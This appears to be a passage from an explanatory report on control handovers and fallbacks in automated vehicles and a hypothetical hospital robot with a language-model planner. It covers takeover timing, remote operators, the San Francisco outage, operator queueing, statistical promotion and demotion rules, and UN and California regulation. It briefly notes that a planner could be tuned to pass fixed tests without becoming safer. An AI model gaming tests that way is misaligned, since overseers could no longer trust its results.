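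A longer deadline helps up to a point. Liang and colleagues find that studies of cars recommend 5 to 15 s, depending on the situation. They propose adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time to set the deadline. In the studies they compare, the buffer averages 6.0 s and the takeover time 2.65 s, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver's first response. If the request comes much too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm. This qualitative relationship does not give the best deadline for a particular car.

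A motorway driver has to take over before the car reaches the difficulty, but the hospital robot stops at the doorway before it requests help, so it can wait for minutes if it is not blocking anyone. The driving results also come from people already sitting at the controls, whereas a nurse may have to cross the ward first. The hospital should therefore measure how long its own staff take to respond, both day and night.

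### After the person takes over

Many studies time a takeover only up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. By that measure, a driver who brakes hard after two seconds without understanding the scene does better than one who looks for four seconds and then steers round the obstacle. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers given 7 s to take over, a common choice, still understood the situation poorly.

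*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars had Level 2 systems, so the drivers were responsible for watching the road and could take over without a request. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the system switched off.

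This shows that danger can peak after the handover, even when the driver has been supervising. It does not show that the drivers made things worse, because Wang and Zhou selected cars that were still closing the gap, and the gap would have kept shrinking for a moment whoever was in control. The hospital robot should therefore keep its obstacle braking on when a porter takes the handle, and switch it off only if the porter deliberately overrides it.

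### A separate ODD for remote operation

Remote operation adds a wireless link that can fail. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the link fails halfway, the car has to rely on its own driving system, which could not handle the site.

Braking in a straight line is not a reliable fallback. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that it could be unsafe on an urban road with another car following. Other designers restrict remote driving to roads with good network coverage, or slow the vehicle down when the connection weakens. These measures help but cannot guarantee a connection, because it depends on other companies' masts and on how many people are using the network.

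Brettin and colleagues therefore propose a *teleoperation ODD*, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without any link. The rule covers both remote assistance and remote driving. A dedicated onboard system could perform the manoeuvre. Since it would only have to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, it might work in conditions that the full driving system cannot handle.

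In their example, the automated system can drive on a dry motorway but not in rain. The dedicated system can reach a safe stop in rain, so a remote operator may take over when a shower starts. Neither system can cope with snow, so nobody may drive the vehicle remotely in snow, however good the connection is.

The hospital's ramp shows how this works indoors. The robot's ODD covers only level floors, but a remote driver could steer it down a ramp with a slope of 1 in 20. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.6 m/s and needs 0.5 s to notice that the link has failed. On the level it then travels

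0.6 × 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.66 m

before it stops. On the ramp, gravity reduces its braking rate from 1.0 to about 0.51 m/s², and the distance becomes 0.83 m. The ramp belongs in the teleoperation ODD only if engineers have tested that stop, the robot can confirm 0.83 m of clear floor, and its brakes can hold it on the slope.

The proposal undermines the popular sales argument that a remote driver can take over wherever the automation cannot continue, because those places are often also hard to stop in safely. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a vehicle with such a fallback is in effect a Level 4 system. Their preprint is conceptual and includes no vehicle tests, and one of them works for Vay, a remote-driving company. The rule still seems right, because a lost connection should at most delay a machine, not leave it without a safe response.

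### What Waymo's and Tesla's remote staff may do

In February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. The table compares the powers that Waymo and Tesla describe in their replies.

| | Waymo (17 February) | Tesla (26 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | Advice, including suggested paths, which the car can reject | Advice, new waypoints, changes to the path and short nudges forwards or backwards |
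| Direct driving | None | A last resort, begun at 2 mph or less and limited to 10 mph |
| Moving a stuck car | Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road's travel lane at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles | A nudge, or direct driving |
| Staff on duty | About 70 for more than 3,000 cars, in the US and the Philippines | In Austin and Palo Alto, number not given |

Waymo says it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's remote operators have greater control and could clear a blocked junction without waiting for someone to arrive, but they depend more on the connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 1.3 m in that time at 10 mph but only 0.27 m at 2 mph, which is a good reason for low speed limits. Tesla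 did not disclose its delays.

In remote assistance, the person's response time is usually much longer than the network delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad, while an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Moving the assistants who work abroad to the US would save about 100 ms each way.

A wrong answer from the remote assistant is a bigger concern. The companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but Markey's office says a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The office attributes this finding to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. A car could check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is much harder for it to check the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

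The hospital can limit this risk by treating an operator's answer as one more input to the gate. If an operator says room 2 is open and the ward system lists it as closed, the robot should stay out until someone at the door resolves the disagreement. Operators who approve proposals all day may also approve a bad one because of automation bias.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The letters therefore show what the staff are allowed to do, but not how much the vehicles depend on them or which company's arrangement is safer.

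### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Cyprus Mail reports that videos showed some of them stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

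Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm their choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Confirmation requests surged and created a backlog, and in some cases the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

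On this account, the cars could cross the junctions, but the extra safety check held them up. Waymo had introduced the check early on, when it had far fewer cars. Hundreds of cars now sent requests at once, all for the same reason, instead of one car at a time as on an ordinary day. Waymo later gave Markey an average answer time of a few seconds, but that average is little guide to how long answers take on a day like that.

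Waymo does not say how many cars waited or for how long. Axios reports that cellular networks also failed, which Waymo's explanation does not mention. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach an operator, and more operators would not have helped them.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the terms used for the hospital robot, this moves some crossings from "act with approval" to "act". The safety of this change depends partly on how often remote staff answered "no", which Waymo has not published. If they almost always agreed, the check added delay but little safety.

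### How many operators are enough?

Suppose the hospital robot's supplier runs one help centre for 500 robots in many hospitals. Each robot asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. The robots make 250 requests an hour, which keep

250 × 1/60 ≈ 4.2

operators busy on average. Four operators can handle only 240 requests an hour, so their queue would grow by ten requests every hour. The table shows what happens with more operators, if requests arrive at random and their lengths vary in the way that simple queueing models assume (an exponential distribution). The last column ignores any new requests.

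| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Time to clear 500 requests made at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 45 s | 100 min |
| 6 | 33% | 11 s | 83 min |
| 8 | 7% | 1 s | 63 min |
| 50 | Almost none | Under 1 s | 10 min |

Eight operators give excellent service on an ordinary day, but would need over an hour to clear a surge. Clearing it in ten minutes takes 50 operators, and few suppliers would pay for that many when each would be busy for only five minutes in an ordinary hour. Similarly, if 1,000 robotaxis each made a one-minute request at once, Waymo's 70 assistants would need about 14 minutes to handle them, even if they ignored every other city.

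A cheaper solution is to send operators fewer questions. If a network fault leaves all 500 robots needing permission to continue without the ward system, one operator can answer once for all of them. But a wrong answer would also reach all 500, so the supplier should combine only questions about a shared fact. Operators would still need to answer separately for each doorway when robots need to know whether it is clear.

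The help centre should also answer robots that block a fire door or another robot before those waiting in bays. Stanford CIS, the law school's Center for Internet and Society, points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. Similarly, if three robots are queuing behind a fourth in a corridor, they do not each need an answer if the one in front can move.

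Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that when its operators are stretched, it can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. This works well when demand builds gradually, but a sudden power cut affects vehicles already on the road. Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, as saying the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University would also add permit requirements as fleets grow.

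### What the machine must do alone while it waits

With five operators, the last robot in the surge waits 100 minutes, so where possible it should stop to request an operator in the last wall bay before a difficult place. Otherwise, it should go to a bay when its hold timer runs out. The fault that caused the surge may also have cut the connection, so the robot must be able to reach the bay without the network, and its battery must last the whole wait.

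The robot's question also goes out of date. If rooms again close at random after 40 minutes on average, a room that was open when the robot asked has a 22% chance of closing within 10 minutes and a 92% chance of closing within 100. The operator should therefore see a new picture when the request reaches the front of the queue, and the gate should check the room again before the robot moves. If the situation resolves itself before the operator answers, the robot should withdraw the question. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers.

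The supplies on board may be more urgent than the robot's question. If the robot is carrying a medicine that a patient needs within the hour, it should tell the ward its location as soon as it starts to wait. If the network is down, it can signal with a lamp and a buzzer. A porter can then collect the medicine without understanding the robot's problem, provided the drawer opens without the help centre.

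## Testing the arrangement and changing the planner's authority

The hospital should test whether that drawer opens when the network is down, before a real failure happens on a working ward. It should also test the gate, the monitor and the fallback. The results will show whether the planner should have more authority or less.

The night shift is a good example (the figures are again invented). The planner is still untested at night, so a fixed program drives 20 rounds a night, each to three rooms, for a total of 60 drives. The hospital would like the planner to take over.

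### From simulation to forced exits

Testing starts in simulation, where a crash can't hurt anyone. The ODD table has ten rows, and setting each value just inside or just outside its limit gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A computer could run them all overnight, but there are too many to stage in a ward. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports that most developers of driverless cars also rely on simulation before real-world deployment because physical tests are expensive and complex.

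A simulated test can fail to create the intended event without anyone noticing. Suppose the script makes a porter step out of a doorway after 8 s, when the robot is expected to arrive. If the planner drives more slowly than expected, the porter has gone before the robot gets there, and the robot passes the test without encountering him. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes software that adjusts the other actors during the run so that the intended event happens. It also measures whether the event happened separately from how the driving system responded. If 1,000 runs produce 600 encounters and the robot handles 588 of them, its success rate is 98%. Counting the 400 runs without an encounter as successes would raise it to 98.8%.

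Simulation cannot show how real floors, sensors and nurses behave. It is also a poor guide to how often a problem will occur, because the engineers chose the mix of scenes.

Engineers next test the real robot by causing faults. They can unplug the laser scanner, cut the wireless link, delay the room status by ten seconds or crash the gate. A frozen camera is a harder test than a dead one, because pictures keep arriving and each looks normal. With eight components, the engineers can test all 8 single faults and all 28 pairs, even if all 256 combinations are too many. These tests show whether the robot detects a given fault and responds correctly, but not how often the fault will occur in service or what happens after a fault nobody thought of.

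Engineers can test the monitor and fallback together by forcing the robot out of its ODD. While the robot is on a round, they wet a floor, switch off the lights or send a test signal from the fire-alarm panel. Since they know exactly when the exit happened, they can measure how long the monitor took to detect it, which is often impossible in ordinary service. However, staged exits may be easier to detect than real ones, because switching off a lamp changes the light instantly, while daylight fades over half an hour and the monitor's output may waver near the limit.

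### Shadow running and limited operation

In *shadow running*, the planner receives live information and proposes drives, but the gate refuses every lease and the fixed program moves the robot. Reviewers then compare the proposals with the ward's records. This tests the planner on real nights, and if it proposes using a corridor that a cleaner has closed, nobody is harmed because the robot does not act on the proposal.

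Shadow running cannot show how the world would have responded to the planner's proposals, because the robot does not carry them out. Suppose the planner proposes waiting at a junction, but the fixed program drives on and a porter pushing a bed stops for the robot. If the robot had waited, the porter would have kept going, and later events might have been different. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gives a similar example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if a car had slowed down, but a prediction built from the original recording shows the pedestrian still walking.

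The planner also never has to recover from its own mistakes, because the fixed program keeps putting the robot back in a sensible place. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one of four reasons why *open-loop* tests, which use recordings, disagree with *closed-loop* tests, in which the system's actions affect what happens next. The other three are that open-loop tests tend to penalise valid alternatives, leave out other people's reactions and miss the effects of the controller. To avoid penalising a valid alternative, the hospital's reviewers should not count it as an error if the planner chooses room 3 first and the fixed program starts with room 1.

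Open-loop results are still useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between scores on four-second open-loop tests and scores on simulated routes lasting several minutes, though only a limited number of systems had both scores. The study suggests that small deviations can grow on the longer routes, for example when a car misses a green light. It also found that the short tests penalised aggressive manoeuvres too little and rewarded defensive driving too much. A hospital planner that waits at every junction could therefore score well in shadow running but obstruct the ward once it is in control.

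*CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary driving recordings into interactive, photorealistic scenes with vehicles on a collision course, which developers can use to train and test a planner. The hospital should reserve some of its scenes for testing only, because a planner that does well on scenes it has already seen may still do badly on new ones.

Limited operation is the first stage at which the planner's choices affect the real ward. The hospital could begin with one robot in one corridor at 0.6 m/s, with a porter approving each drive. The porter's presence may make the results look better than they should, because visitors who would block an unaccompanied robot may step aside for a member of staff. A small trial is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. At 60 drives a night, a failure that happens once in 10,000 drives would take an average of 167 nights to appear.

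### What to measure

Suppose the hospital forces 200 exits and then runs the robot for several weeks of limited operation. It should report six measures:

| Measure | Definition | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed exits | Share of exits with no alarm in time for the fallback to work | 10 of 200, or 5% |
| Detection delay | Time from the exit to the alarm, including the slowest cases | Median 0.4 s, longest 1.5 s |
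| Unnecessary withdrawals | Times the planner lost authority although there was no exit | 2 a night |
| Fallbacks that reach the MRC | Share of started fallbacks that end in an acceptable stable state within the time limit | 171 of 190, or 90% |
| Harm during fallback | Injuries, collisions, blocked doors and late medicines from the alarm until the robot resumes or someone removes it | 3 blocked doors in 190 fallbacks |
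| Operating time lost | Share of planned time in which withdrawals kept the robot from working | 24 min of a 12-hour night, or 3.3% |

The 90% excludes the ten exits for which no fallback started in time. Counting them, 171 of the 200 exits, or 85.5%, ended with the robot in an acceptable state. With so few tests, the true share of exits with no timely fallback could plausibly be as high as 8%.

The longest delay matters more than the median. Engineers who assumed a delay of 0.5 s calculated that the switch to the fallback must begin 1.80 m before a wet floor. With a delay of 1.5 s, the distance is

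1.2 × (1.5 + 0.1) + 1.08 = 3.00 m.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) recently stopped using a well-known measure of this kind. Driverless-car companies used to report every *disengagement*, meaning any time the autonomous mode was switched off during testing. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and did not give meaningful safety insights. Companies now report takeovers that follow a malfunction or loss of performance serious enough to prevent the system from driving reliably. They also report immobilizations of driverless vehicles, which California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, defines as stops in an active travel lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the vehicle.

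The change is reasonable because the old count could reward a company for telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over. But an early takeover may prevent a crash even when nothing has malfunctioned, and the new count of system failures would leave it out. The hospital should also record precautionary interventions, but report them separately.

### How many trials are enough?

The hospital decides that the planner may take over the night drives if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the drives it proposes are wrong. A wrong proposal counts as a failure even if the gate blocks it, because the gate will not catch every one.

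If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the drives are independent, the chance of n drives without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The hospital therefore needs 2,995 drives without a failure, which take 50 nights. A planner that fails once in 1,000 drives or more often has less than a 5% chance of passing this test. The probability that a planner that passes is good enough also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. For other targets, the number of failure-free drives needed is about 3 divided by the permitted failure rate.

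If the test allows one failure, the condition is

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the hospital needs about 4,740 drives, or 79 nights. Allowing two failures raises this to about 6,290.

The longer test, which allows one failure, is less likely to reject a good planner by chance. A planner that fails on average once in 10,000 drives has a 92% chance of passing it, compared with a 74% chance of completing the shorter test's 2,995 drives without a failure.

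### Checking the results before the end

The hospital has to choose between these tests in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 2,995 drives if there have been no failures, and otherwise to continue to 4,740 and accept one failure. A planner that fails once in 1,000 drives now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. A third chance at 6,290 drives raises it to 9.4%. Restarting the count after every failure is much worse, because even a bad planner will eventually complete 2,995 drives in a row without failing. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 19,000 drives on average, which the hospital would complete in less than a year.

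One correction is to divide the 5% between the planned checks. If each of two checks gets 2.5%, the planner must complete 3,688 drives without a failure, or about 5,570 with one failure.

*Sequential testing* lets the hospital check after every drive. A simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. Each good drive multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, divided by its probability at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The planner passes when the score reaches 20.

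For a planner that fails once in 1,000 drives, the expected factor is

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1,

so the score does not rise on average. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no upward trend has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The 5% limit therefore holds however often the hospital looks.

With this freedom, the planner needs 3,327 drives without a failure instead of 2,995, or about 5,880 with one failure instead of 4,740. Bensalem and colleagues see such "anytime-valid" methods as a promising basis for updating safety estimates as data arrive, but note that the methods give less precise estimates and that nobody has yet worked out how to use them across several layers of safeguards.

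### What breaks the calculation

The three drives in a round come from a single plan, so one misunderstanding can make all three fail. If drives in the same round always succeed or fail together, 60 drives give only 20 independent trials. The hospital then needs 150 nights instead of 50 to reach 2,995 trials.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when results are correlated, a test without failures can sometimes give less confidence than one with a few. This is probably because a long run without failures can mean either that the software is reliable or that its failures come in clusters and the next cluster has not arrived. They also found that if assessors have too little confidence in a system before the test, more good results will eventually lower that confidence. The hospital needs evidence to assume that results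 are independent, although this assumption is not always too optimistic.

Testing on too many easy routes causes a different error by making the planner's failure rate look lower than it will be in normal service. Suppose the planner fails only at busy junctions, once in every 200 drives that include one. If 10% of test drives include a busy junction, the overall failure rate in the test is 1 in 2,000. If 30% of drives in normal service include one, the rate there is 1 in 667, which is above the hospital's limit. The test should use the same mix of routes as normal service and report results for difficult routes separately.

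The surroundings can also change after the test. A refurbished ward, a new cleaning schedule or extra beds in winter make the old results less relevant. As Waymo expands to 15 US cities, its cars keep encountering situations for which they have no scripted response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

The test also depends on reviewers noticing wrong proposals. If they notice only 80%, a recorded failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means a true rate of 1 in 800, and the planner would need about 3,740 drives with no recorded failure to support the original claim. The hospital can measure how many errors reviewers notice by adding known errors to their files.

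### What still counts after a model update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test results count as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Bensalem and colleagues follow the same principle in requiring fresh runs for a replaced model.

Throwing everything away is expensive, however. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. They begin with three judgements:

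- They are 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- They are equally confident of this for summer.
- They are 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

Many sets of prior beliefs fit these judgements, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the tests. The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is at least 84.4%. Another 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raise it to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

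This is a sensible compromise, but much of the confidence comes from the initial judgements. The 90% figure is based on difficult scenarios being less common in summer (9% of scenarios, compared with 14%), but those percentages do not determine it. The study also keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites related research that reuses evidence from before a change, for example by assuming the change was an improvement.

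That assumption is hard to defend for a new language model, which may plan better routes but misread the cleaning log more often. If the hospital carried over evidence by starting the new version's score at 2 instead of 1, the new version could pass about 770 drives earlier, but a bad version's maximum chance of passing would double to 10%.

The hospital can save effort in safer ways. It can reuse the brake and scanner test results if the update did not affect those parts. It can also run both versions on 3,000 recorded drives. If they make the same proposal in 2,940, reviewers who have already checked the old proposals need to examine only the other 60. This finds many new mistakes with little reviewing, though it misses the same kinds of mistakes as shadow running. Fresh trials are better for estimating the planner's failure rate.

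### A rule for the night shift

The hospital counts each round as one trial, since its three drives share a plan. A round fails if any proposal in it was wrong.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| From shadow running to *act with approval* | The score reaches 20 in shadow running, and at least 190 of 200 forced exits end in an MRC with nobody hurt |
| From *act with approval* to *act* | A new score, starting at 1, reaches 20 on rounds the robot has carried out, with every permitted corridor included |
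| Down one level | Two failed rounds within any 500 |
| Back to shadow running at once | An injury, entry to a closed area, a blocked emergency route or a new version of the planner |
| Up again after a demotion | Engineers have found and corrected the cause, and the score starts again at 1 with a higher target |

The 85.5% in the earlier example would block the first promotion. The rule skips *recommend*, because at that level a porter would have to make the deliveries by hand.

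Promotion is slow because each of the two steps requires a score of 20, which takes at least 3,327 rounds, or 167 nights, to reach. Ten robots with the same planner in similar hospitals could collect that evidence in 17 nights, but each hospital would still have to check its own corridors.

Demotion needs much less evidence than promotion, because a wrong demotion only puts the fixed program back in charge. If the planner deteriorates until it fails once in 100 rounds, the rule demotes it after about 200 rounds on average, or ten nights. If it fails once in 1,000 rounds, demotion takes about 3,540 rounds. A planner that fails once in 10,000 rounds would lose a level only about once in 29 years.

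A rule that demoted the planner after any single failure would be too sensitive. Even that good planner would fail about once every 500 nights, and if it then needed 167 nights to regain its level, it would spend a quarter of its time demoted. A single serious event should still lead to demotion, because the hospital should not risk a second one.

Raising the target after each demotion keeps a bad planner from passing just by trying repeatedly. If the target stayed at 20 and the planner had a 5% chance of passing each time, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Doubling the target to 40, then 80 and so on keeps the total chance below 10%, however many attempts there are.

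However high its score, the planner would still need approval to enter a patient's room.

### California's permit stages

California uses a similar sequence for driverless vehicles. Under the rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer tests with a driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The table gives the minimum autonomous miles from the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, on testing, and *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*, on deployment.

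| Permission sought | Ordinary vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | 10,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 without a driver | 10,000 without a driver | 500,000 without a driver |
| Specified changes to a deployment permit | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

The tests must cover the whole intended ODD, which reduces the problem of easy routes. However, the mileage is only a minimum for applying and provides little evidence about rare accidents. Driving 50,000 independent miles without a certain type of failure would support a failure rate below about one in 16,700 miles at 95% confidence. The DMV also examines the failures that companies report, and must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*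 (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the regulations do not define that phrase. California's rule is harder to predict than the hospital's, but it lets officials consider how serious each failure was.

California requires an amended deployment permit for seven kinds of change, including new areas, new types of road and different operating hours. The hospital's move to the night shift would be one of these changes, but a new software version would not. A company may therefore need 25,000 test miles to add two hours to its operating day, while replacing the driving model would not by itself trigger the same requirement. Manufacturers must validate their updates, but for a planner built on a language model, the hospital's automatic return to shadow running after an update is safer.

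California can also reduce permission in steps. The DMV may limit the number of vehicles, the area, the weather or the hours, or require a test driver to return. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once if a hazard is imminent. To have a restriction lifted, a manufacturer submits data on how it has addressed the problem. The deployment rules do not set a new mileage requirement for this. Such data may be enough for a faulty map, which engineers can correct and check directly. If the planner made the mistakes, an explanation of the repair is weaker evidence than a new series of trials.

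## What approval rules require

California's permits apply only in that state, but regulators elsewhere have written or are writing rules for automated road vehicles, ships, aircraft and industrial machines. These rules differ in who defines the operating conditions, what the machine must do when it leaves them, who is responsible for the fallback, and what must be reported afterwards.

### The legal status of the UN rules

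In June 2026, the vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two sets of rules for *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving while they are switched on. The two texts impose similar duties but have different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 is part of an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a model for countries to write into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the GTR agreement should then start adopting all or part of the model, or tell the forum in writing why it cannot.

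Regulation 185 will enter into force at about the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice of 30 July. If there were 60 countries, it would take 13 objections to block the regulation. If it is not blocked, it will still not take effect on that date in countries that have objected or chosen to start later. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly one month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

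The forum's vote was enough to establish the GTR, but a GTR doesn't bind manufacturers until a country adopts it, so as of October 2026 neither text binds a carmaker directly. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

### What a carmaker has to show

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer defines the ODD and must show that the vehicle is safe within it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, argues that manufacturers will define the ODD precisely without detailed instructions, because a loose definition gives them more to test. That is true only if someone requires evidence for the whole ODD. Otherwise, a vague ODD adds no testing and makes the product sound more capable. The Alliance also found the draft GTR unclear about how a manufacturer may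 change the ODD after approval. The hospital makes such a change when it adds the night shift to its planner's ODD.

According to a summary of the draft by Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, the vehicle must manage the transition safely at the edge of the ODD and, where necessary, reach an MRC. (In the UN texts, the M stands for "mitigated".) The rules set out when an MRC is required but not how the vehicle should reach it or where it should end up. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's working papers, describes proposed guidance that the vehicle should normally end fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. This description does not cover where the vehicle stops, so a car blocking the exit of a fire station would meet it.

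The draft is more specific about collisions, after which the vehicle must stay where it is unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. This rule would have prohibited the Cruise car's attempt to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it. The Alliance objects that in many places no such agent will arrive soon. A waiting car could block a road for some time, but this is usually less harmful than dragging someone along it.

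Some systems may hand over control to a *fallback user*, a person who must be ready to drive. The forum's working groups are still discussing what should happen if that person does not respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed requiring the system to end the handover and go to an MRC in that case, and to skip the handover if there is too little time for one. The proposals came after the June vote, so the adopted text is probably not explicit on either point.

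The manufacturer presents a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this the draft GTR's "center of gravity". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the forum's Japanese co-chair on the subject explained that the rules rely more on an audited safety management system, the safety case and reports from service than on tests with a pass mark.

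That approach suits a language-model planner, because developers could tune a planner to pass a fixed set of tests without making it safer in other situations. But it depends on the people who assess the argument. Authorities can demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. The UK has since found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, so a manufacturer might pass the assessment without anyone checking that it meets those requirements.

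The standard is also hard to measure. It requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports wants strict rules and the Alliance wants flexible ones, but both object that the draft does not explain how to show that a system meets the standard. A rule that a hospital robot must be as careful as a competent porter would have the same problem. The hospital's limit of one wrong proposal in 1,000 is easier to check, because two reviewers with the same records could agree on whether the planner had met it.

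### When the fallback stops in the wrong place

The draft GTR requires manufacturers to notify authorities of critical events promptly, follow up on significant and critical events soon afterwards, and report periodically on wider trends. Reportable events include a failure to achieve an MRC when one is necessary.

In April 2026, SAE International commented that this wording did not require a report if the vehicle reached an MRC in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occurred during the MRC. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the comment, in which SAE also pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. SAE proposed new wording for this item, apparently to keep the list of reportable events within what the rule required rather than to widen the duty to report.

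The hospital's invented test results show why the wording matters. Of 190 fallbacks, 19 did not end in an acceptable state. Suppose the robot did not stop in time in 12 of these, and stopped in the wrong place in the other seven, three times in front of a door. A report limited to missed MRCs would give a failure rate of 12/190, or 6.3%, instead of 10%. The supplier could reduce the reported rate to zero by making the robot brake wherever it was, but the robot would then block more doors.

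The adopted wording probably still has this gap. The published summary of June's final changes mentions the fallback requirements and data recording, but not the list of events to report. In September, the UK circulated a paper on unresolved questions about MRCs, including reporting after an MRC and how some systems should record what happens after an ODD exit.

Some of these stops may be reportable for other reasons. The list also includes failures to meet the driving requirements, according to another comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Those requirements cover reacting properly to emergency vehicles and avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance might be reportable even if its fallback counts as successful. A car that stops just past a blind bend might not be reportable, even if other drivers narrowly miss it.

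A third category covers performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk. However, a proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* refers to how well a system drives within its declared ODD. If the forum adopts that narrow reading, the category may not cover a bad stop after the system leaves its ODD either.

Manufacturers could also report warning signs that precede crashes. The European Commission has presented research on data covering 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A measure like this might detect the near misses at the bend, but it would not detect a car blocking a fire station.

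### The United States

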